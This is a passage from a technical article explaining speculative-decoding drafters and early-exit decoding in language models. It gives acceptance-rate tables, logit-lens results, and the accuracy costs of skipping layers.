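| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, as released | 84% | 63% | 45% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, drafter retrained | 83% | 79% | 76% | 74% |
| Nemotron 3 Super, as released | 81% | 74% | 70% | 41% |
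| Nemotron 3 Super, drafter retrained | 83% | 79% | 77% | 75% |

Each rate counts only drafts whose earlier tokens all passed, so the chance that a whole draft passes is the product of the rates. For three tokens from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, that is .84 × .63 × .45, or 24%, with the released drafter and 50% with the retrained one. A full seven-token draft passes about 0.2% of the time with the released drafter and about 15% with the retrained one.

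DeepSeek had trained its module to draft a single step, but at later positions the module has to work from its own outputs. Retraining mixed such outputs into the drafter's input and changed nothing else in the model, so the steep fall in the first row doesn't mean that the model's hidden states lack information about the text beyond two tokens. An acceptance rate, like a probe's score, is therefore only a lower limit on what a better drafter or probe could extract from those states.

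The nearly flat rates after retraining are also easy to misread, because a draft reaches position 7 only if six guesses in a row were right, which happens mostly in predictable passages. The 74% rate applies to those passages, not to a typical point in the text.

Acceptance varies widely with the kind of text. The next table shows the average number of tokens, out of a maximum of eight, that one pass of the full model yields with the retrained drafters.

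| Kind of text | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Nemotron 3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|
| Answers based on supplied documents | 4.86 | 5.38 |
| Maths | 4.54 | 5.34 |
| Code | 4.48 | 5.45 |
| Summaries | 4.17 | 4.55 |
| Creative and other writing | 3.44 | 3.48 |
| Role-play | 3.16 | 2.94 |

Drafts fail sooner in open-ended writing than in code or answers based on documents. Code follows strict rules, and answers based on documents can copy phrases from them, while open-ended writing leaves more choices at each word.

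### High acceptance without a plan

Drafters that don't use the large model's hidden states can also do well. In an example from Leviathan and colleagues, a model with 97 million parameters needed 9 passes to write a 38-token sentence about the Japanese stock market, and a text-only drafter with 6 million parameters supplied the other 29 tokens. Even drafters based on word counts have some success. One that used only the previous token had about 20% of its tokens accepted when the full model was translating English into German. In *Towards Green Text Generation* (2026), one based on counts of four-token sequences had 22% accepted on general prompts.

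These drafters work because many tokens are easy to predict from the text so far, and the full model's acceptance rate closely follows the probability the drafter gives each token. According to *Give the Drafter a Second Chance to Guess* (2026), the full model accepted 95.6% of drafted tokens with a drafter probability of at least 0.9, about half of those between 0.5 and 0.6, and 7% of those in the lowest-probability group.

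A drafter can have a high acceptance rate even if the model prepares nothing in advance. As with probes, it would be more informative if a drafter that reads the model's hidden state outperformed a text-only drafter of the same size, though this still would not prove planning. Better evidence would come from particular tokens, such as rhyme words, that a text-only drafter misses but a drafter can predict by reading the hidden state before they are emitted.

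### Early exit

Some systems save time on the next token itself through early exit. The software reads a prediction from an intermediate layer and skips the remaining layers if the prediction looks certain enough. This works only for tokens whose prediction is already settled before the last layers.

*Layer-Level Control of Language Model Execution in Agent Frameworks* (2026) tests Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, on 5,000 prompts that ask for a decision. It applies the logit lens after every layer and counts how often the top token is already the final one.

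| Layer | 23 | 29 | 32 | 33 | 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same top token as the full model | 0.2% | 11% | 32% | 63% | 78% |

One layer before the end, more than a fifth of predictions still differ from the final choice. Hu (2026), in *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation*, also used the logit lens and found that the predicted token settles only in late layers in most of the six open models tested, which have 7 to 21 billion parameters.

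The logit lens reads middle layers poorly, so it makes tokens appear to settle later than they do. Kaplan (2026), in *One Size Does Not Fit All*, compared the plain unembedding, which the logit lens uses, with a trained matrix like the tuned lens's, halfway through a small 24-layer Qwen2.5 model. He counted an early prediction as acceptable if it was among the full model's most likely tokens that together make up 90% of the probability. The plain unembedding produced an acceptable token at most 1.4% of the time, and the trained matrix did so 61 to 78% of the time.

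Kaplan used such a matrix at layer 14 of a 28-layer Qwen2.5 model and set a separate confidence threshold for each kind of text, so that 90% of the tokens emitted early were acceptable. The software could then emit 96% of tokens early for arithmetic word problems, 67% for extracting facts from news passages, 22% for explanations in English and 8% for the same explanations in Chinese.

Newer models seem to offer less room for early exit. In *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) compared each layer's logits with the final ones, which a real system couldn't do without running every layer. Even so, on MMLU exam questions, Llama2-7B could skip only 4.7% of its layers before accuracy fell by more than five points. Qwen3-8B could skip only 0.1%, and gpt-oss-20B did best at 7.3%. The team didn't train a matrix to turn the middle layers' hidden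 states into logits, so these figures probably understate how many layers could be skipped with a better method. They also found that gpt-oss-20B's overall logits form early, while closely matched candidate tokens keep changing rank.

Even when most tokens seem settled, the others can determine whether the answer is right. Kaplan gave three models sixty arithmetic problems each, and all three solved every problem when they ran in full. With early exit at half depth and a threshold of .7, stricter than the .30 used for the 96% figure, they solved 10, 12 and 28. One problem asked for the mileage of a car that travels 75 miles on 5 gallons. The full model answered 15 miles per gallon, while the early-exit version introduced a figure of 1,000 miles and then began repeating itself.

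Kaplan points out that such a response has about 200 tokens, of which perhaps five contain the answer, so errors in those five barely change the average. Some of the damage may instead come from the key-value cache. A token that exits early leaves gaps in the cache, which the software fills with estimates that are then used to compute later tokens.
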